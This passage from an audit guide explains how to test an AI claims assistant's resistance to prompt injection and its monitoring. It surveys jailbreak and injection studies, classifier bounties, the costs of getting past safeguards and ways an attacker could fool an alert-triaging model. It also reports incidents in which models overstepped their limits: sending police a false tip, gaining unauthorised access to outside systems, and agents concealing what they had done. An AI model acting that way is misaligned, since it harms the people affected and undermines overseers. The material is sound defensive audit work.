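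A fixed attack can also make a useless defence look perfect. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed in every scenario even with no defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of them. An auditor who tested only the defended agent with the fixed attack might have credited the defence for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. The auditor should therefore run every attack both with and without the defence.

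Nasr and colleagues deliberately made the tests hard for the defences. Their software had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually does not, and they set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be defeated, not how much effort that would take. They did not test defences in which the model plans its actions before it reads any outside text. Most of their attacks could not have worked against that design, though it suits only some tasks. Their results therefore count against filters and training, but not against limits in ordinary software such as the insurer's £500 cap.

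### What the original result would have certified

Meta SecAlign is an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against the model in 96% of scenarios.

Suppose the insurer had built its assistant on this model and the auditor had relied on the developers' figure of 2%. That rate would miss the insurer's own pass mark of 1%, but the AICM guideline on hardening sets no pass mark and auditors often tolerate a deviation rate of 5%, so the auditor could easily have concluded that the hardening was effective. If 2,000 doctored documents arrived in a year, the insurer would have expected about 40 wrongful payments, costing at most £20,000 in total.

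The two percentages measure different things, however. The 2% is the share of single attempts that worked, while the 96% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked. Even if every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, half of all attackers would succeed within 34 attempts, because

(1 − 0.02)^34 ≈ 0.50.

In the scenarios where the search software succeeded, it needed a median of 37 attempts, which is very close to the number implied by the developers' figure. That figure may therefore have been a fair estimate of the success rate for one attempt, but it would be a mistake to read it as the share of attackers who succeed.

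A result of zero can also mislead when every test uses the same attack text. The fixed attack failed against PIGuard in all 80 scenarios, which by the formula for a clean sample gives an upper limit of 3.7% on the success rate, but only for that text. The filter would have returned the same result each time the text was repeated, so the auditor could have run thousands more tests without learning that other wordings would succeed in 71% of scenarios.

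### Competitions among human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and software both attacked 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the software succeeded in 69% of them. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software. People did better largely because there were many of them, which is a reason to hire several specialists who work separately.

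Success rates from a contest are a poor guide to how much a defence helps, because participants vary in skill and choose how much effort to spend on each challenge. Someone who has found a working attack may also resubmit it with small changes. Participants attacking an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9.3% of attempts without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it, but the filter is unlikely to have made the agent weaker.

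The Gray Swan contest was much larger and found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks that the user typed directly. This suggests that the insurer should test invoices more than claimants' messages. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, the success rate came close to 100% for most models within ten tries.

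Newer models do much better on that selection. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and still near zero after 100 attempts. This may reflect a real improvement, but the attacks in the selection were already known by 2026.

A later Gray Swan competition focused on hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its reply. AI developers helped design and fund the competition, and some of their employees co-authored the paper.

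Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 would have met the insurer's pass mark of 1%, yet participants attacked it successfully in 13 of 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 500 attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

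Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An auditor who builds a fixed test set from attacks on a weak model will tend to overestimate how secure a strong model is. Many attacks also failed when the team repeated them on the original model, so a single failed repetition does not show that a developer has fixed the weakness.

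### Anthropic's classifiers

Some of the best evidence for model-level controls comes from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic runs a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards for most harmful requests on a subject.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four versions of the filters. Attackers had to get answers to eight questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

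| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Checks each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, thorough second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Version for live use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's version for live use revealed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. This version refused only one real request in 2,000.

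The ranking of the four versions is less certain than it appears in the table. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The newest version may well be the strongest, but luck could explain its lower rate. Between some of the tests, Anthropic also changed the questions, the prizes and the model behind the filter.

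Bounty hunters may not be the strongest attackers. Nobody in the bounty found a way to get all eight answers from the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. An auditor who relied only on the bounty would have missed them.

The rate of 0.5 per 100,000 attempts is also not comparable with the insurer's 1% limit for the claims assistant, under which a single wrongful payment counts. In Anthropic's test, an attack that extracted one dangerous answer but failed on the other seven questions would not count as a high-risk vulnerability.

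### From minutes to hours of expert work

Government testers have measured safeguards by the time it takes to defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse and apply it to the first model. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute attributes the difference to extra layers of protection, including filters like Anthropic's, and to faster repair of known weaknesses.

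The institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Protection varied widely between developers, and open-weight models were especially hard to protect because their users can remove the safeguards. More capable models were not reliably more robust, so the insurer cannot assume that paying for a more capable model will improve resistance to doctored invoices.

Results from 2026 show a similar spread. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presented FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks.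 It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

The safeguards of some widely available models are very easy to bypass. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time, and that a public jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested models with 1,849 prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the two best less than 1%.

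Most published figures for the newest models are attack success rates. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of obtaining help with chemical weapons in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Digital Applied (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's system card (the document that accompanies a model's release), that adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. These rates help compare models under the same test, but the one-attempt figures don't measure how quickly a persistent attacker would improve.

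### Effort as an audit measure

Many security controls only have to make an attack too slow or expensive to be worthwhile. Testing laboratories, for example, rate safes by how many minutes they withstand skilled attackers with tools. Similarly, an input filter that takes a specialist a week to bypass can still meet its objective.

Measuring effort also lets the insurer compare the cost of an attack directly with what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose a specialist whose time is worth £125 an hour needs 30 hours to find a doctored invoice that works. The attack costs £3,750, and each payment is at most £500, so the attacker needs at least eight payments to make a profit. The filter is strong enough if the insurer notices the fraud before the eighth payment, because the attacker then loses money. The insurer can't make this comparison from a success rate of 0.5% or 2% unless it also knows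 the cost of each attempt.

Effort has serious problems as a measure, though. The first person to find an attack does nearly all the work, so once an attack that took seven hours to find is published, others can repeat it in ten minutes even if the safeguard has not changed. New tools can also reduce the effort required. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so earlier estimates of expert hours may already be too high.

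The hours spent attacking a safeguard are hard to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier Anthropic bounty, estimates the total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic based the estimate on usage logs and calibrated it with participants' own reports, which it warns may be too high. At the low end of the range, the safeguard withstood less than half as much work as at the high end.

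Successful attacks are often too few to support a precise average. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours of testing Anthropic's version for live use. If vulnerabilities were found at a constant average rate, that result would be consistent at 95% confidence with anything from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. The institute's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours is based on two tests, and another expert might have taken much more or less time.

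An auditor could make the measure more reproducible by specifying the following:

- the harm, and the evidence that counts as a success
- the attackers' previous results, their access to the system, and their tools, including AI models
- when the clock starts, and how software records working time
- a reference system, such as last year's filter, that the same people also attack
- the time needed to reuse a successful attack on a new claim

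The reference system matters because attackers differ between audits. If this year's specialists need 20 hours to get past the new filter and 10 to get past the old one, the auditor can report that the new filter took them twice as long. That ratio is likely to vary less between audits than the 20 hours alone, provided that some specialists start with the old filter and others with the new one, so that practice does not always favour the same filter.

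Several attackers also need to work separately. Suppose five specialists each spend 30 hours on the claims assistant and none obtains a payment. If at least half of all such specialists could succeed within 30 hours, the chance of five failures would be at most

(1/2)^5 ≈ 3%.

The auditor could then state with about 97% confidence that most such specialists would need more than 30 hours. With the three specialists in the insurer's plan, the confidence would be only 87.5%. Even the larger test would provide little information about the fastest 10% of specialists, who may be the most likely to attempt the fraud. Five specialists would cost £18,750 at £125 an hour, which an insurer protecting small payments might reasonably refuse to pay.

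Auditors should use both measures. The success rate on a fixed test set is still better for comparing one version of the filter with the next. Time to the first payment is a better headline result for tests by specialists, as long as the auditor also reports the number of attackers and the cost of reuse. Reporting only that the specialists had a 0.2% success rate would hide whether they got in on the first morning or the last afternoon.

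A third possibility is to rate how serious each successful attack is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to deploy. The last two criteria would distinguish a trick that works on one strange invoice from a template that anyone could copy.

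### Applying the results to the claims assistant

None of these tests included the insurer's filter, prompt or payment tool, and small differences between systems can greatly change the results. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was still 57.1%.

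The settings matter too. Cisco, which sells security products, found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded about 45 percentage points less often when one model's reasoning mode was on. An auditor should therefore check that a published test used the same settings as the insurer before giving its result much weight. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their success rates as measures of security in real use. Their attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A fraudulent garage would have neither advantage, so in that respect the test was harsher than real life.

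The competition was milder in other respects. Each attack had only one turn with the agent, while a real claimant can exchange many messages with the insurer. Cisco found that Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 2.19% of single-message attacks and 11.16% of multi-message attacks, while GPT-5.4 failed against 2.74% and 24.68%. Multi-message attacks were less successful than single-message ones against some other models, so an auditor cannot apply a standard correction to single-message results. The insurer's attackers may also have months to work, while its specialists have 40 hours each.

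Most tests of expert effort concern weapons or cyberattacks, so they provide almost no evidence about false insurance claims. Even where the subject is the same, the parties may disagree about what counts as harm. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

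The insurer could face the same kind of dispute. Suppose a doctored invoice causes the assistant to tell a claimant that the insurer has accepted the claim, but no payment is made. The test plan counts only payments in the dummy account, so the attack would count as failed. The claimant might still hold the insurer to the promise, and the auditor would have no result to report on it.

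## Testing monitoring and retesting after changes

Adaptive attackers got past nearly every safeguard in the published tests, so the insurer also needs to detect attacks that succeed. This monitoring is in one respect easier to audit than the filter, because an auditor who stages a fraudulent payment knows exactly what the insurer should detect, while nobody knows how many wordings would defeat the filter.

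### What the AICM requires of monitoring

Five objectives cover most of the subject.

| Objective | Requirement | Example for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| LOG-05 Audit Logs Monitoring and Response | Detect unusual activity in security logs and act on it in time | Staff investigate a garage that sends 40 invoices in one night |
| LOG-14 Failures and Anomalies Reporting | Tell the accountable person immediately when monitoring fails | An engineer gets a call when the assistant's logs stop arriving |
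| LOG-15 Input Monitoring | Log and monitor all inputs, including their content | The insurer keeps the text of each invoice the model reads |
| LOG-16 Output Monitoring | Do the same for outputs | The insurer keeps each reply and each request for a payment |
| MDS-10 Model Continuous Monitoring | Track performance to find sudden shifts | Staff notice that the share of claims the assistant approves has jumped |

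MDS-10 is the least useful of these against fraud because an average over a million requests hardly changes when a hundred of them are attacks. It is better suited to detecting when the developer has changed the rented model.

For control LOG-05, the Cloud Security Alliance asks a model provider's auditor to hold interviews and make seven checks of records. The auditor verifies that the provider monitors its logs, has rules for spotting anomalies, and dealt with the anomalies it detected. An attack that raised no alert cannot appear in a sample of alerts, so the auditor could complete all seven checks even if the system misses most attacks. Similarly, an auditor who samples former employees from a list of disabled accounts will miss anyone whose account was never disabled.

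The steps for LOG-03, on security alerts, come closer to a real test. The auditor verifies that alerts "generate notifications when defined security event thresholds or metrics are met". Triggering an alert is much better evidence of this than reading the settings, although reading them would arguably satisfy the wording.

### Planting events and timing the response

The auditor can plant events that the insurer should notice, then record what share was detected, how long detection took, and what staff did in response. The events must already have got past the filter and the model, because a doctored invoice that the filter blocks tests the filter rather than the monitoring. Suitable events include an attack that worked earlier or a payment that the auditor triggers directly.

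Part of this test has to run on the live system, because staff watching a test copy know its alerts are exercises. The auditor can use dummy policies and a bank account that the insurer owns. One manager should know the schedule, so that nobody reports a staged fraud to the police. Some of the events should take place at night and at weekends.

Suppose the auditor plants 60 events over two months, with these results.

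| Planted event | Number | Raised an alert | Staff stopped the payment within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment caused by a doctored invoice | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Payment made with a stolen key | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Small payments to one bank account through several policies | 20 | 9 | 4 |

Overall, 78% of the events raised an alert, but detection was weaker in the last row because the insurer's rules examine one payment at a time and often miss a pattern across several policies. The miss rate in the first row may also be higher than it looks, since two misses in 20 are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 28%.

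The auditor should report the median and longest delay, and list undetected events separately. Without that list, monitoring that missed more events would appear faster.

LOG-05 requires "timely" action without setting a time limit, but the insurer can work one out. In the earlier example, an attacker who spent £3,750 finding a doctored invoice that worked needed eight payments of £500 to make a profit. If the attacker collects two payments a day, the insurer has about three days to notice.

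A quicker test is to write a fake entry into the log and see whether it triggers the alert rule. This doesn't test log collection or the staff's response, so the auditor should say which parts the test covered. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic corrected it to clarify that its red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

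LOG-14 needs its own test because a screen with no alerts looks the same whether there were no attacks or no logs. The auditor can disconnect one server's log feed for an hour, with the insurer's agreement, and see who finds out. If the first person doesn't respond, the alarm should automatically go to someone else, and the Alliance has auditors check for this.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a month, counting messages, documents, emails and tool results, and 100 of them are attacks. The monitoring detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests. The monthly alerts are then

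100 × 0.90 + 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 90 + 1,000 = 1,090,

of which 90, or about 8%, are real. With the insurer's own estimate of 2,000 doctored documents a year, or about 167 a month, the share would still be only 13%. Better detection barely helps, whereas fewer false alarms help a great deal.

| Attacks detected | Ordinary requests flagged | Alerts a month | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% |
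| 99% | 0.1% | 1,099 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 190 | 47% |

At ten minutes each, 1,090 alerts would take about 182 hours a month, more than one full-time employee could handle. If staff had time for only 300 and picked them at random, they would see about 25 of the 90 real ones. The advertised detection rate of 90% would be about 25% in practice, so the auditor should follow each planted event through to the response.

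Hiring someone to read all the alerts would probably be poor value for this insurer. If the filter and the model meet the pass mark, only about one of the 100 attacks leads to a payment, so the employee would spend the month preventing a loss of £500. Monitoring payments would make more sense. If 10,000 requests a month end in a payment, the same false alarm rate would produce ten false alarms. The insurer would still need a separate check for leaks of claimants' medical details, because those involve no payment.

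Another option is to filter the alerts with a second model. If it kept 95% of the real ones and discarded 90% of the false ones, staff would receive about 186 alerts a month, 46% of them real. But the second model would also read the attacker's text, and a hidden instruction might cause it to dismiss the alert. Some of the planted events should therefore contain instructions aimed at the second model.

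The auditor must measure the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 ordinary requests without a false alarm.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had recorded an action by one of its models but failed to notice it for 72 days. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites.

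At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

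Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Most accounts say Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police had not known about the tip before then. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

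An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic kept records of its tests would have found this record in place. The action may have been hard to spot because filling in a form is ordinary work for a model assigned that task. A monitor designed to catch break-ins would have been unlikely to flag it.

Anthropic also had trouble deciding which records to search. In July it reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, its testing partner, knew the test machines had a live internet connection until additional monitoring revealed it.

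That review missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found them in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, people would have had to read about 9,200 transcripts.

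Anthropic reported on 9 September that the wider search had found no other cases as severe as the break-ins. It discovered the police tip 19 days later, but it considers the tip much less severe, so the two findings are compatible. Still, a search for serious incidents provides only weak evidence that there were no minor ones.

Anthropic changed its monitoring twice. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the police tip, since the model was supposed to have internet access.

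In October Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure, and it built tools that blocked all the reported cases in tests. Testing against those cases is a sensible minimum, but it covers only a fixed set of known cases. An auditor would also test the tools on unwanted actions their builders had not seen, and on ordinary form submissions to count false alarms. The auditor would ask for a number in place of "reliably".

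Some evidence suggests that monitoring can catch such behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or concealed what they had done. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the catalogue includes only discovered incidents, so an agent that had erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in it.

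### Tracing an action to its source

The model left the name and contact fields on the police form empty, so the police had little chance of tracing the tip to Anthropic. The insurer needs to be able to trace its assistant's actions from its own records.

Suppose a payment of £480 goes out at 2:14 on a Sunday morning, and the payment system's log attributes it to "claims-assistant", a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person. The log would look the same whether the model requested the payment after reading a doctored invoice, an engineer who had the account's key made it, or a nightly email-sorting job that shares the account made it.

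The following records would help the insurer tell them apart.

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| The claimant or scheduled job that started the request | Who or what set off the action |
| Identifiers of every document in the model's input | Whether an outsider's text could have caused it |
| Model name, filter hash and prompt version | Which version of the assistant acted |
| The exact tool call and the tool's answer | What the model requested and what happened |
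| Service account, key and machine | Which program had permission, and where it ran |
| Any approval by staff | Whether a person agreed to it |

Each entry needs the same request number, and the servers' clocks must agree (LOG-06), or nobody can put the events in order. LOG-09 covers the content of log records. The Alliance has auditors check the records for the event type, time, actor, source and model version, and for identifiers that link related events. An entry that lists "claims-assistant" as the actor could pass the check on actors without explaining the Sunday payment.

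The auditor can test attribution by making 30 payments on the test copy, ten by each of the three routes, and giving the insurer's staff only the payment numbers. The result is the share of payments that staff trace to the correct route. If they confuse the email job with the assistant, giving each its own service account would be an easy fix.

Employees' use of agents causes a similar problem. If a claims handler lets an AI agent work through the handler's login, the logs record the agent's actions as the handler's. The Cloud Security Alliance tells an AI customer's auditor to check, under AIS-11, which requires security boundaries for agents, that the company monitors how its staff use such tools. The auditor could run an approved agent under a test employee's login and see whether the logs show which actions were the agent's.

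AIS-13 requires the insurer to run tools in isolated environments, and the control's steps for model providers include assessing how well monitoring detects unusual tool calls. The auditor can run a small program in the environment that tries to open an outside website and read another claimant's file. The environment should block both attempts, and staff should receive an alert. The website test takes seconds and would probably have revealed the open connection in Irregular's test environment.

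The auditor should not rely on the model providers' steps for IAM-18, Agent Access Restriction. The objective is to limit each agent to the tools it needs, but the steps deal with user consent and removing users' records from training data. An auditor could complete them without learning which tools the assistant can use.

### Keeping evidence and protecting personal data

The text that explains a payment may also describe a claimant's injuries. LOG-15 requires the insurer to log the content of every input. Under its audit steps, however, the insurer should not store sensitive content unencrypted, and should log some kinds of sensitive data only when needed. LOG-08 requires technical measures that let service customers remove sensitive data from logs or replace it with tokens.

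Removing too much personal data can destroy the evidence. In the series of small payments, the bank account number is both personal data and the only link between the policies. If the insurer blacks it out, staff can no longer connect the claims. The insurer can instead replace each number with a consistent token, such as "account 7193", so that staff can still see that ten claims were paid into one account. A few authorised people can keep the table that matches tokens to account numbers.

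Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. Data protection law generally requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs, but an investigator may not need the data until long after the event. A 30-day limit would have deleted the record of the Philadelphia tip before anyone looked for it. A 90-day limit would have kept that record but not the record of the January incident, which took about seven months to surface.

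The insurer could encrypt the full text and keep it for 90 days, or longer if it relates to an alert or a disputed payment. It could keep tool calls, version numbers and document hashes for the whole audit period and until the auditor has finished. With a hash, the auditor could confirm that a garage's copy of an invoice matches the one the assistant read, but could not recover an invoice the insurer had deleted.

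The auditor's own access is limited too. Under LOG-08, the auditor examines the logs of customers who use the removal measures, but may skip this step by citing a company policy that forbids it. The Alliance suggests a test environment as an alternative. The auditor could submit claims from invented people, with 100 made-up names, diagnoses and account numbers in total, then search the logs for them. If four remain, the software missed 4% of this set. The auditor should also check that the removal left the hidden instructions in those claims intact.

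A clean result in the test environment shows little about the live logs if the settings differ, so the auditor should compare the settings. If the auditor can see neither the live logs nor their settings, the auditor should record a gap.

### Why a conclusion about a model expires

A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a past period, but customers reasonably use it to judge the months that follow, because a control like the nightly leaver program usually keeps working until someone changes it. This reasoning is much weaker for the claims assistant.

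The insurer released 14 versions of its filter in a year, so each ran for an average of about 26 days. An attack test in September covers only one of them. The rented model and the standing prompt can also change.

A system's resistance to attack can fall even if nobody changes the system, because a newly published jailbreak saves later attackers most of the work. An attack test therefore applies to a point in time, like a Type 1 report. Logs can support the statement "The filter screened every document from January to December", but an attack test supports only a statement such as "On 10 September, this version resisted these attacks".

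A&A-03 in the AICM requires audits in response to significant changes or emerging risks. The Alliance lists updates, retraining and new uses as examples of changes, and tells an AI customer's auditor to ask how the company maintains assurance when a supplier changes a model. The matrix does not define "significant", so the insurer should write down its triggers in advance. The following triggers would suit the claims assistant.

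| Trigger | What to retest | When |
|---|---|---|
| New filter version or filter setting | Fixed attack set and ordinary documents | Before release |
| Change to the standing prompt | Attacks through every route for outside text | Before release |
| New version of the rented model | Automated attacks, ordinary documents, then specialists | Before switching |
| Unexplained change in the rented model's behaviour | Fixed attack set | Within one working day |
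| New tool, new route for documents or higher payment limit | Pass marks, attacks on the new part, planted events | Before release |
| Published attack on a similar model or filter | That attack, adapted to the assistant | Within five working days |
| Wrongful payment | The same attack and variations on it | As soon as staff have contained the loss |
| Six months without a specialist test | New attacks by specialists | Within the following month |

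An emergency fix, like the one the engineer released on a Saturday, cannot always wait for the full test. The insurer could allow such a release with a lower payment limit until the test is complete. For supplier changes, the Alliance also has auditors ask whether the customer has a fallback or can return to the earlier version. The insurer should try switching back, because the developer may have withdrawn the old model.

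To notice an unannounced change, the insurer could send the rented model the same 50 doctored invoices every day, with the filter off and the payment tool disconnected. Suppose the model normally follows 5% of them, or two or three a day. If the insurer retests whenever the model follows eight or more, it would retest about once a year by chance alone. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the chance of triggering a retest would be about 12% each day, so the insurer would wait eight days on average. These figures assume that each result is independent. A larger set would shorten the wait but cost more to run.

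### Continuous auditing

Continuous auditing means collecting evidence and testing controls throughout the year, mostly with software. It works well when the test of a control has an exact answer. A program can compare the running filter's hash with the approved hash every hour. It can check every leaver's account instead of a sample of 60. Each night, it can request a £501 payment on the test copy to confirm that the tool refuses it. These checks would find a fault within a day.

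The software can also rerun the fixed attack set every night. This would show whether a new prompt had weakened the assistant against old attacks, but even a year of clean results would not show that the assistant can resist new ones. The auditor should leave the secret part of the set out of these runs, because the engineers see the results every morning.

Other parts of the audit need a person. Software can record that an employee closed an alert in four minutes, but it usually can't determine whether the employee read the invoice or was right to dismiss the alert. It can confirm that the threat analysis under MDS-06 has a recent date, but someone has to decide whether the analysis left out an obvious attack.

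The program that collects the evidence is itself a control, and it may miss the same things the insurer misses. If it takes its list of filters from the incomplete registry, it will never check the two unregistered versions. The auditor should find out where that list comes from, and who can change the program's rules or mark a failed check as an exception. Stopping one server's hash reports for a day would also show whether the dashboard still marks that server as passing.

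## Reporting the result and judging what a certificate is worth

By the end of the audit, the auditor has a file of samples, hashes, attack records and staged frauds. The insurer's customers will see much less, perhaps only a badge on a website. The value of that badge depends on who examined the controls, what they tested and how much of the result they reported.

### The routes to a public listing

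STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme for AI services. Companies that complete one of its routes appear in the STAR Registry, a public database that buyers can search. *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* describes two levels. At Level 1, a company assesses itself with the AI-CAIQ, the questionnaire based on the AICM. Level 2 adds an outside auditor.

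Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing* sets out who does the work on each route.

| Route | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | The company | Its own controls, by answering the questionnaire |
| Level 1, Valid-AI-ted | The Alliance's scoring software | The company's written answers |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 27001 | An accredited certification body | The information security management system and the AICM |
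| Level 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | An accredited certification body | Both management systems and the AICM |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certification body | The AI management system and the AICM |
| Level 2, SOC 2 | An accounting firm | The SOC 2 criteria and the AICM |

Every Level 2 route also requires a questionnaire that has passed Valid-AI-ted.

A self-assessment is only as accurate as the company's knowledge of its own systems. The insurer could answer "yes" when asked whether it separates instructions from documents, without knowing that accident descriptions reach the model among its instructions. Publishing the answers still has some value, because customers can compare them with what they see and challenge the insurer if an answer is false.

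Valid-AI-ted uses a language model to score a company's self-assessment. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the badge means that the self-assessment met the Alliance's benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". The software scores only written answers and doesn't test the company's systems, so a polished answer about a broken control could score higher than a clumsy answer about a working one.

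A company can also try again. The Cloud Security Alliance charges non-members $595 for up to ten scoring attempts within a year, with detailed feedback. Suppose a questionnaire falls slightly short of the standard, but the scores vary enough for it to pass 20% of the time. The chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.20)^10 ≈ 89%.

The feedback should make a pass even more likely. That is good if the company uses it to fix its controls, but rewriting the answers takes less work. The company earns the same badge however many attempts it needs, so a customer who sees only the badge can't tell whether the company passed on its first attempt or its tenth.

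The certification routes bring in someone who can ask for evidence. The ISO/IEC 27001 route suits a company that already holds that certificate and doesn't want a separate AI management system. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that on the ISO/IEC 42001 route, the standard shows that a management system exists and the AICM adds an assessment of specific controls. Whichever route the company takes, the customer should read the scope statement on the certificate, because a certificate for the insurer's head office and data centre might not cover the claims assistant.

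The SOC 2 route leads to an examination that accountants call SOC 2+, which adds criteria to SOC 2 because SOC 2 has no AI-specific part. For the claims assistant, a Type 2 report on this route would be the most informative result, because it includes the accountant's tests and their findings. The customer has to obtain the full report, since a line in the registry can't include that detail.

### What "Level 2" has meant since 2025

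The Cloud Security Alliance launched STAR for AI in October 2025 and opened Level 2 on 20 November. Its *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lists the original requirements as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score. Under those requirements, a certification body audited the company's AI management system, but the company's answers about AICM controls needed only a software assessment.

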